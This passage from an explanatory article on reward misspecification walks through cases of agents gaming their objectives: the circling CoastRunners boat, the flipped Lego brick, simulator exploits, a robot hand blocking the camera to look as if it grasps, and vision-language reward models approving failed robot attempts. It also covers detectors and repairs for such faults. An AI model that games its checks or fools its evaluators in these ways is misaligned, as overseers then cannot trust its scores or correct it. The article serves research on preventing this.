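The equal penalty for retreating also makes reaching the goal the best option, but it does not fully cancel the bonus for approaching. An agent that starts at A approaches before it retreats, and discounting makes the later penalty count for slightly less than the earlier bonus. Circling is therefore worth 1.05 more than standing still, although they are worth the same in the original task. This flaw is small compared with the original one because further laps add less and less. The *Goal* task in Safety-Gymnasium,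 a set of simulated environments for testing agents, uses a reward of this type. The reward at each step is the previous distance to the goal minus the present distance, multiplied by a constant. An agent loses by retreating what it gained by approaching, so it cannot keep collecting the same reward as the bicycle did.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result. Unless the designer knows something more about the task, any change to the reward that is not potential-based may make a worse policy look best. The only exception is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

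The reasoning is simplest without discounting. Suppose that a bonus depends only on the state the agent leaves and the state it enters, and that two routes from X to Y earn different total bonuses. In a task where the agent must choose between those routes, the original reward could favour the route with the smaller bonus, but by less than the difference in bonuses. The agent would then choose the wrong route. The bonus is therefore safe in every task only if all routes between the same two states earn the same total. In that case, the designer can pick a starting state, define $\Phi(s)$ as the total bonus earned on the way from there to $s$, and write every bonus as a difference between two potentials.

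Some other bonuses are also safe. In the four-state loop, a bonus of 0.1 for each approaching step would have been safe, because endless circling would earn about 0.55 and riding to the goal about 1.08. But the designer has to know the size of the loop and the reward at the goal to be sure of that. The potential-based form works even when the designer knows very little about how the task behaves, which is usually the case when someone needs a learning algorithm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the theorem by working out all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

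The designer could rewrite the footballer's reward in this form by giving a higher potential to states in which the player has the ball, instead of rewarding each touch. Winning the ball would then add reward and losing it would subtract reward, so letting the ball go and touching it again would bring no lasting gain.

### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known circling agent comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, OpenAI, 2016) explains that most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games.

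The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a wide circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

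The last comparison matters most. Human players were presumably trying to win the race, so beating their scores might only show that they had not been aiming for targets. But if no normal run of the course can match the score from circling in the lagoon, then circling is better under the written objective, and a better learner would not have gone back to racing. This makes the boat a clearer case of a misspecified objective than the bicycle, whose circling may have been only a stage in learning something better.

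Potential-based shaping would not have helped. The theorem guarantees that the bonus preserves the best policy for the original reward, which here was the game score. Suppose circling has a return of 12 and finishing the race has a return of 10. A designer might add a potential that rises along the course to draw the boat towards the finish. If the starting potential is −5, shaping adds 5 to both returns, making them 17 and 15, so the boat would still end up circling in the lagoon once it had learned well enough.

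Krakovna and colleagues describe the same boat differently, treating the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This is reasonable if the original reward is for finishing the race and the targets are added as guidance. On that reading, we can use the theorem to identify the fault and find a possible repair, which is to subtract reward when a target reappears as well as giving it for the hit. But OpenAI's agent had no separate reward for finishing that this repair could have protected, so someone would have had to write one.

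OpenAI suggested three ways to get a better objective instead of adjusting the score. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, and since nearly all people would try to finish the course, it would do the same. People could also judge the agent's runs, and Amodei and Clark thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Finally, the agent could train on many similar games and infer that racing games are usually about finishing. They warned that such an inference could also be wrong. An agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is a minor matter even where it is dangerous. These were proposed research directions, and the post reports no tests of them on the boat.

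### A sound bonus can still mislead a learner

The theorem compares policies by their full returns. During training, a learner has to estimate those returns from limited experience, so a bonus that is harmless in the end can still cause problems before training is finished.

Suppose, for example, that the potential in the bicycle task is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and that every final state has a potential of zero, as the proof requires. If the agent falls at the start, 1,000 metres from the goal, the ride ends, the potential jumps from −1,000 to 0, and the agent receives a bonus of 1,000 points. The theorem still holds, because an agent that stays upright receives the same 1,000 points in bonuses over the rest of the ride. But if the penalty for falling is 1 point, the agent has to estimate returns to within about a tenth of a percent before it can tell that falling is worse.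 Early in training, it receives a large reward for falling and very little for anything else. A potential on a much smaller scale would reduce the problem.

Sarsa and similar algorithms keep estimates of return, known as Q-values, which need starting values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates throughout training as a learner that gets no bonus but starts with Q-values based on the potential. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess at the returns. A good guess greatly reduces the exploration the learner needs, but the learner has to correct a bad one and may run out of training time first.

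The ideal guess for each state would be the return that the best policy can obtain from it. If the potential used these returns, the expected immediate reward, including the bonus, would be zero for the best action in any state and negative for any worse action. The agent could then act well by looking only one step ahead. But a designer who knew all these returns would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use rough estimates. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

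Distance to the goal is often a poor measure of progress. If a wall stands between the agent and the goal, the shortest route may first lead away from the goal. A reward based on straight-line distance draws the agent up to the wall, where any small change in behaviour lowers its reward. This is a *local optimum*, a policy that is better than any slightly different one but is not the best overall. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) reports that simple distance-to-goal shaping often fails for this reason, and proposes an additional distance-based reward, calculated by comparing pairs of practice runs, to help the learner escape. Unlike the circling bicycle, the agent gains nothing by staying at the wall. It stays because it never follows the longer route far enough to discover that that route leads to more reward.

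*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* mentions later algorithms that reached the bicycle's goal without shaping. When designers do write detailed rewards for robots by hand, the rewards can contain simple errors. *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot simulator, trains small wheeled robots to drive in a commanded direction. Its reward multiplies the robot's forward speed by a measure of how closely its front lines up with the command. When the command pointed behind them, the robots learned to drive in reverse, because their forward speed and alignment were then both negative and the product was positive. The product in Khepera's score could not fail in this way, because each of its factors lay between 0 and 1.

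The tutorial points out that reversing may be acceptable for these robots, and it does move them in the commanded direction. If the designer wanted them to turn round first, no choice of potential would produce that behaviour, because potential-based shaping doesn't change which behaviour is optimal under the original reward, and the faulty product is that reward. Counting negative forward speeds as zero would remove the reward for reversing.

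## Robot arms and simulated walkers that satisfied the measurement instead of the task

The bicycle and the boat kept earning reward for movements that made no overall progress. A designer can try to avoid that by rewarding a result, such as one brick standing on top of another. But a computer still has to detect the result, and other outcomes may pass the same check. In robotics, the check may be the height of one point on an object, a distance calculated by a physics simulator, or the opinion of someone watching a video.

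### The upturned brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds (150 steps of 50 milliseconds). A reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else matched the task, but the arm earned it too rarely to learn from it, so the researchers added shaping rewards for the intermediate stages.

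| Stage | What the program checked | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | The point where the fingertips would meet is close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasping | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stacking | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

The fullest version also included rewards that rose gradually, from 0 to 0.125 as the hand approached the brick and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried the brick towards its place. Only this version taught the arm the whole task from scratch. With rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking, but without the gradual ones, the arm learned to grasp but not to stack.

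Popov and colleagues based the reward for grasping on the brick's height, reasoning that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. While they were designing the reward, however, the arm learned to flip the brick over. This earned the grasping reward because the program was measuring height from the wrong point on the brick.

Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the brick's bottom face. Suppose both bricks have height $h$. The first brick's bottom face is at height 0 when the brick stands upright on the table. It is at height $h$ when the brick lies upside down on the table, and at about $h$ when the brick stands upright on the other brick. A reward that depends only on the height of this face is therefore the same for flipping as for stacking, and flipping is much easier.

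Their account suggests that the reward grew with height, but Krakovna corrected this in a comment on the forum copy of DeepMind's post. The arm received a fixed reward once the face was more than 3 cm up. A reader had asked why the arm did not place the brick upside down on top of the other one. That would have raised the face to $2h$, but it would not have increased the reward.

The stacking reward should have made flipping a poor choice in the long run. Flipping earns 0.25 per step, or at most 37.5 per attempt, whereas policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100. Popov and colleagues do not say whether the stacking reward was active when the arm flipped the brick. If it was, the arm had settled into a local optimum that the bad measurement made easy to reach.

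The reward had problems besides the measuring point. In another failed version, the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it. The grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began, so any small movement towards the goal lowered the reward. In a third, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was no use for stacking.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more complete description of the result, in which the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. Popov and colleagues also found a way to remove the need for intermediate rewards. They started attempts at random points along the path of an already trained controller, so the arm sometimes began with the brick almost in place. The plain reward of 1 for stacked bricks was then enough,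 and the arm learned the task in a million steps. This method requires a person or a controller that can already do much of the task. In 1,000 simulated trials from random starting positions, the trained arm stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time.

### Tall creatures that fell over

Karl Sims had a similar problem in 1994, when he evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. The evolutionary algorithm changed both their bodies and the small neural networks that moved their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Sims scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep moving.

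A rough calculation shows why height raised the score so much. If a rigid tower $L$ metres tall topples while its base stays in place, its centre moves sideways by $L/2$. Over ten seconds, its average speed is $L/20$ metres per second, so a 10-metre tower scores 0.5 metres per second without using a joint, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. A walking creature needs both suitable limbs and a controller that moves them in the right order, and either one alone may score nothing.

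The simulated physics was correct here, since a real tower would also fall. But the simulator started each creature upright, which gave a tall one a lot of energy it had done no work to gain and could turn into speed by falling. A real robot built this way would fall once and stay down until someone lifted it. Even in simulation, a longer trial would have exposed the problem, because the same fall gives one-sixtieth of the average speed when measured over ten minutes instead of ten seconds. Sims fixed it by letting each creature's body settle before he began to reward movement.

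Peter Krcah, who later evolved creatures to jump, had to change his score more than once. He first measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, which rose about 7 cm, but also tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then measured how far the block that started nearest the ground rose above it. A motionless tower now scored nothing, but some very tall creatures improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. Each had a few heavy blocks on top of a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. As with the Lego brick, the score measured the height of one part, which could be raised by turning the whole object over.

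### Mistakes in the simulator

Other creatures gained speed from errors in the simulated physics. Sims evolved swimmers in a simulator that used the Euler method, which calculates motion in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The small errors usually did little harm, but they built up during fast movement. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them energy that the simulator added by mistake and let them swim at unrealistic speeds.

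A weight bouncing on a spring without friction shows where such energy comes from. Its total energy should stay constant, but at each step the simplest Euler method multiplies it by

$$1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

where $\omega$ is how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step in seconds. With 100 steps per second, a slow oscillation of 1 radian per second gains about 1% in energy each second. At 20 radians per second, or roughly three bounces a second, the energy grows about fiftyfold each second. Selection for speed would therefore favour fast twitching over slow strokes, even though a real motor would have to supply all the energy for either.

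In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop simulated planes landing on an aircraft carrier. A plane's hook catches a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The score favoured smooth stops that put little stress on the plane and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but the algorithm almost immediately produced nearly perfect results, even for heavy bombers. The solutions braked so hard that the number for the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the program recorded no stress. On a real ship, the same settings would have applied an enormous force to the plane, the cable and the pilot.

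In both cases, the solution scored well because the simulator was wrong, so there was no reason to expect it to work on a real machine. A simulator's errors will make some behaviours look better than they are and others look worse, and a search for high scores keeps the ones that look better. The best score from a long search is therefore less trustworthy than an ordinary one. Fixing each error helps, and Sims's creatures evolved realistic movements after he fixed the errors in his simulator. But Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about how the system works, which a designer can also make about a real machine.

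Testing on hardware removes the simulator's errors and can also show that a strange solution is a good one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many approached it by spinning in an off-centre path. Spinning looked less efficient than the standard design, which steers smoothly towards the light, but it still worked at high speeds, was less affected by differences between robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. These robots were doing the task, unlike the spinner that Floreano and Mondada anticipated.

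Unintended solutions also arise in physical hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The circuit worked perfectly, but only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and it depended on quirks of that particular chip.

Lehman and colleagues think that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended. Their collection of 32 stories, chosen from 90 submissions, can't be used to measure how common such failures are, and neither can Krakovna's catalogue. The collection is valuable because the researchers who saw the failures supplied the accounts, often explaining why the failure happened and how they fixed it.

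### Learning the reward from people

A designer can show people examples and ask which is better, instead of listing every condition for success. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how much reward each moment of behaviour deserves.

The agent begins by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far, while the agent learns to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Its new behaviour supplies more clips for the person to compare.

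To connect rewards with choices, the researchers assumed that a person usually prefers the clip with more total reward. They wrote the probability of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 as

$$\hat P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If clip 1 is ahead by 1, it is about 73%, and if it is ahead by 3, about 95%. Training changes the predictions to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

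With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, without giving the agents the real reward. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant backflip.

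### The hand in front of the camera

The OpenAI post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The post does not report how often the trick occurred or how well the robot grasped afterwards.

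A single camera makes this mistake easy because it records the direction of each object but gives only indirect clues about distance. A hand well in front of a ball can cover the same part of the picture as a hand around it. If the two clips look alike, evaluators will choose each about half the time, and the formula will fit equal rewards to both. Training then does not favor the harder movement. The error was in the evaluators' choices, which the reward model may have predicted accurately.

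Collecting more of the same comparisons would therefore not have helped, although it does help when the reward model is wrong about what people prefer. Christiano and colleagues tested this by gathering comparisons only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips had not taught the reward model enough about the behaviour that the agent developed later. People can correct this if they are asked for comparisons throughout training and can see what is wrong. They could not see it when the hand was in front of the camera, so the researchers had to change the picture.

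Human evaluators also can't judge what they can't see. The original rewards for the simulated robots included a penalty for large joint forces. Christiano and colleagues removed it because the forces were invisible to evaluators, so a reward that included them would not represent the evaluators' preferences well. On a real robot, large forces can wear out motors, and a designer who cares about that has to measure them separately. The instructions also told evaluators to judge only what they saw in the clip. This kept the answers consistent, but a movement with bad consequences a few seconds later could still win the comparison.

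Comparisons are still a large improvement for tasks such as the backflip, which people can recognise more easily than describe. An evaluator would probably have rejected the upturned Lego brick without having thought to forbid it. However, the objective becomes whatever looks right to the evaluator, so the designer has to check what the evaluator can see as carefully as they would check a formula.

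### Rewards written or scored by models

In 2023, a system called Eureka used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions as computer code. It trained simulated robots with these functions, then had GPT-4 revise the code based on the results. This saved designers work, but the reward was still a formula running in a simulator, and it could contain the same kinds of errors as one written by a person, such as measuring from the wrong point on a brick.

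Much of the work in 2026 uses *vision-language models*, which take in pictures or video along with text, to score the robot's behaviour. A designer can then describe the task in a sentence instead of writing a formula or collecting thousands of human judgements. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task in which a vision-language model gave a reward of 1 when it classified the task as complete and 0 otherwise. The model often gave the reward too early, and the agent collected more of it as training went on without ever completing the task.

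The researchers could see the failure because the environment also recorded true success. Someone training a real robot may not have such a record, and the rising reward would then look like progress.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) uses the same comparison to sort failures into two kinds. In reward hacking, the model's scores indicate success when the robot has failed. In "signal-limited" failures, the scores are correctly low but too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, most failures were reward hacking. SOLE-R1, a model built to reward robots, failed more often in the signal-limited way. Signal-limited failures are safer because the developer can see that the robot has not learned the task.

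All the models the paper examined made three recurring errors. They missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when things merely looked right, such as when a part was close to its target or lined up with it. The last two errors closely resemble the case of the hand in front of the camera. A vision-language model can save people time, but if it uses the same camera as a human evaluator, it lacks the same information.

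*RoboReward* (2026) documents similar mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's model for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It gave only 2 out of 5 to another robot that had successfully opened a drawer. These examples were chosen to illustrate the errors, so they don't show how common such errors are.

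Even a low error rate on ordinary videos would not be very reassuring. Suppose a model wrongly approves 5% of failed attempts, always because the hand is blocking the view. It would be right about 95% of the failures in a test set, but a robot trained on its scores can learn to block the view on every attempt, and the model would then be wrong every time. Wrongly rejecting good attempts does less damage, because it slows learning without giving the robot a false target. A useful test therefore requires training a robot on the scores and then checking independently whether the robot did the task.

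*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language models can give contradictory rewards to the same robot behaviour when someone paraphrases the instruction. A designer who uses these models to provide rewards could therefore change the objective unintentionally by rewording the instruction.

Several remedies are meant to make the model look more carefully before it gives a score. *D&A* (2026), short for "Describe and Assess", attributes many errors to models assuming that the robot in the video will succeed, which leads them to report progress in failed attempts. In its method, the model first describes what happens in the scene, writes down what complete success would look like, and then scores the attempt against explicit criteria. According to the paper, this matches or beats models given additional training for the job, and robots can learn efficiently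 from the scores. It is also cheaper, because additional training needs expensive data from real robots and has to be repeated for every new base model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* instead uses demonstrations of the task to improve the instructions given to the model.

These methods should help most when the video contains evidence that the model missed. If the hand hides the object, a more careful description cannot recover what the camera did not record. A second camera or a touch sensor in the gripper could supply the missing information, as the white lines did for OpenAI's evaluators.

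## Rewards for self-driving cars and traffic control

People discovered the upturned brick and the hand in front of the camera only after training the robot. A designer can also test a reward before training by calculating how it scores behaviours that everyone would rank the same way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this method to test rewards that other researchers had published. Most of these rewards scored a crash higher than leaving the car parked.

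### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. They included every paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues focused on driving. They examined ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details, because only one had fully described its reward, discount rate, time step and conditions for ending a drive. The table lists their eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, and failing any of the others is a warning.

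| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no argument that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and none of the 8 examined closely gave such an argument |
| Preference order | The drive that people consider worse scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
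| Learnable loopholes | Trained cars have a bad habit that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as comfort | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | The reward counts the same harm twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Researchers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
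| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping rewards encouraged habits such as staying in the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. These usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A mild loophole appeared in a racing game, where the reward led cars to stay in the middle of the track instead of taking the best line.

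Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had already removed the worst loopholes. A team would train an agent, watch it drive and change the reward until it drove acceptably. This removes only the loopholes the agent has found, so the same reward may fail with a different algorithm or longer training.

### When a crash scores more than parking

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared the return for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the return for a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return.

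One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. Knox and colleagues report that the reward gave one point for each metre of progress and a little more for gaining speed. It subtracted 2 points for moving completely into the other lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashed halfway would score about 501 points and a parked car would score 0. Another reward subtracted 10 points for a collision, but a car at the ideal speed earned that much in about a fifth of a second. Small rewards at every step outweighed a larger amount that counted only once, as with the footballer's touches of the ball.

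### How much risk a reward allows

A reward can rank parking above a certain crash and still allow far too many crashes. The indifference test finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Suppose that arriving is worth 100, crashing −10 and staying parked 0. If a fraction $q$ of trips end in a crash, the average return from driving is

$$100(1-q) - 10q = 100 - 110q$$

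This reaches zero when $q$ is 100/110, so driving scores better than parking unless more than about 91% of trips end in a crash. The crash penalty would have to be 999,900 points instead of 10 for parking to score better whenever more than one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash.

Knox and colleagues applied this test to the two rewards that had passed the previous check. For one, a reward for crossing an intersection, they estimated returns of 0.8 for crossing safely, −10.1 for crashing on the way and −1 for waiting until time ran out. Under this reward, crossing scores better than waiting as long as fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. The crossing was about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash per 0.11 km driven. For the other reward, it was one crash per 1.02 km.

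They compared these distances with police-reported crash rates for American drivers. To set a low standard, they took the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash most often, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk from being over the legal alcohol limit. Under all nine rewards, a car could crash more often than this drunk teenager and still score better than a parked car. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often and still score as well as a parked car.

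The factor of 2,000 is rough because it depends on assumed speeds and route lengths, and the human figures leave out unreported crashes. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world standards. But the gap is so large that moderate errors in these estimates would not change the conclusion. The test also does not measure how often the trained cars crashed. A crash usually ends the drive and forfeits the remaining reward, so an agent that can avoid crashing still has an incentive to do so.

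Researchers have a practical reason for keeping the crash penalty small. With a penalty of 999,900, an inexperienced agent could improve from crashing on half its trips to crashing on one in a hundred, and staying parked would still score better. The agent might therefore stop driving before it learned to drive well. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. They left both ideas for others to test.

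Choosing the rest of the reward is also difficult. If a designer measures progress as the share of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others, though most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing such different outcomes by putting a price on all of them. For deaths, this could be the value that governments place on a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020.

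*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for checking driving rewards and called for an automatic one. It judged some of the eight checks impractical to do by hand, such as finding out whether a reward encourages any unwanted behaviour in complex traffic. A designer needs only arithmetic to compare the rewards for crashing and staying parked, but can't calculate the score of a bad behaviour they haven't thought of.

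### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately trained agents on faulty rewards to see what happened as the agents became more capable. They used simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, and insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward, which they used only to measure performance, and trained agents on proxy rewards that each contained one of three kinds of error.

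In a *misweighting* error, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, the true reward may count both commute time and acceleration, which affects carbon emissions, while the proxy penalises acceleration too lightly. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as mean speed instead of mean commute time. In a *scope* error, the proxy covers too small an area or too short a period. For instance, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

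| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
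| COVID-19 | Gives too little weight to health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

### The car that never merged

In one traffic simulation, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The agent sets the acceleration of each self-driving car, given the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly in front of and behind it. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the mean speed of all the cars.

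Agents with smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the mean speed because the highway traffic did not have to slow down, but it left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car stays on the ramp, nine cars travel at 20 metres per second and one at 0, for a mean of 18. If it merges and the other nine slow down so that all ten travel at 15, the mean falls to 15. A reward based on mean speed is therefore higher when one driver is left stranded on the ramp.

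Mean commute time gives the opposite ranking. If each of the ten cars has 3 km to travel and the ramp car merges, every journey takes 200 seconds. If the ramp car waits, the other nine journeys take 150 seconds each. The mean for all ten then exceeds 200 seconds once the ramp car's journey passes 650 seconds, or about 11 minutes, and keeps rising while the car is stuck.

The measures conflict because speed cannot fall below zero, while a journey can last indefinitely. The stopped car lowers the mean speed from 20 to 18 however long it waits. With three cars on the highway instead of nine, the mean speed would be 15 whether or not the ramp car merged, so a test on a quiet road might not reveal the fault. A designer could have found the fault before training by comparing these two outcomes, but only if they had thought of leaving a car on the ramp.

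### What changed as agents became more capable

Pan and colleagues varied the number of adjustable values in the agents' networks by factors of between 100 and 10,000. In general, agents with larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell sharply at a particular network size, where the agent also began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. In the highway case, the behaviour switched from merging to blocking the ramp. A designer who tested only networks below that size would have seen no sign of the blocking.

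Longer training could have a similar effect. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues trained an agent with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. The same proxy had caused no misalignment when they compared networks of different sizes, so passing that test did not mean the proxy was safe.

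The researchers also varied how precisely a traffic agent could control its cars by rounding each acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, giving the agent better information through more testing lowered the true reward slightly.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks typically flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

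Two of the failures depend on debatable choices of true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. Its policy was worse only because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before they could see many signs of infection. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the cost to a patient with little money. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed these roles in the same simulation, making health the true reward and using a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. The highway case is stronger evidence because few people would defend stranding a driver.

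### Why the fault is hard to spot

Laidlaw and colleagues also found that mean speed looks like a good proxy because higher mean speeds went with shorter commutes when the self-driving cars drove much as people do. This link held because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. Optimising mean speed broke it, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

The true reward in this experiment was negative, so scores closer to zero were better. Human-like driving scored −2,280, and an agent trained on mean speed scored −57,380, about 25 times worse. An agent trained directly on the true reward scored −930. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent on mean speed with a penalty for straying from the situations and actions common in human-like driving, and it scored −1,150. They also support this method with a theorem.

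Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could identify bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy, which came from a small or medium-sized network and behaved acceptably. The detector compared this policy's actions with those of an unknown policy in the same situations and treated large differences as suspicious. Its score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

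Three detectors scored between 45% and 89% on five tasks, and each scored below 60% on at least one. On the highway merge with mean speed as the proxy, the best detector scored 71% and the other two scored 53% and 55%. Each task included only 10 to 23 policies, so these figures are imprecise. A basic limitation of the approach is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better.

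Another option is to repair the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, again found that rewarding mean speed led cars to block the ramp. Their method learns a correction to the proxy from preferences between runs by the trained agent and runs by a reference policy. When the proxy ranks two runs wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse run rather than raising it for the better one. The repaired rewards held up under longer training in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation. The researchers generated the preferences from the true reward, so people's judgements might not work as well.

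### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

Researchers still use the traffic and pandemic simulations, for example in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), but this later work mostly compares remedies rather than agents of different sizes. The newer evidence about size is mixed and comes mainly from language models trained to score well with a reward model or another automated judge.

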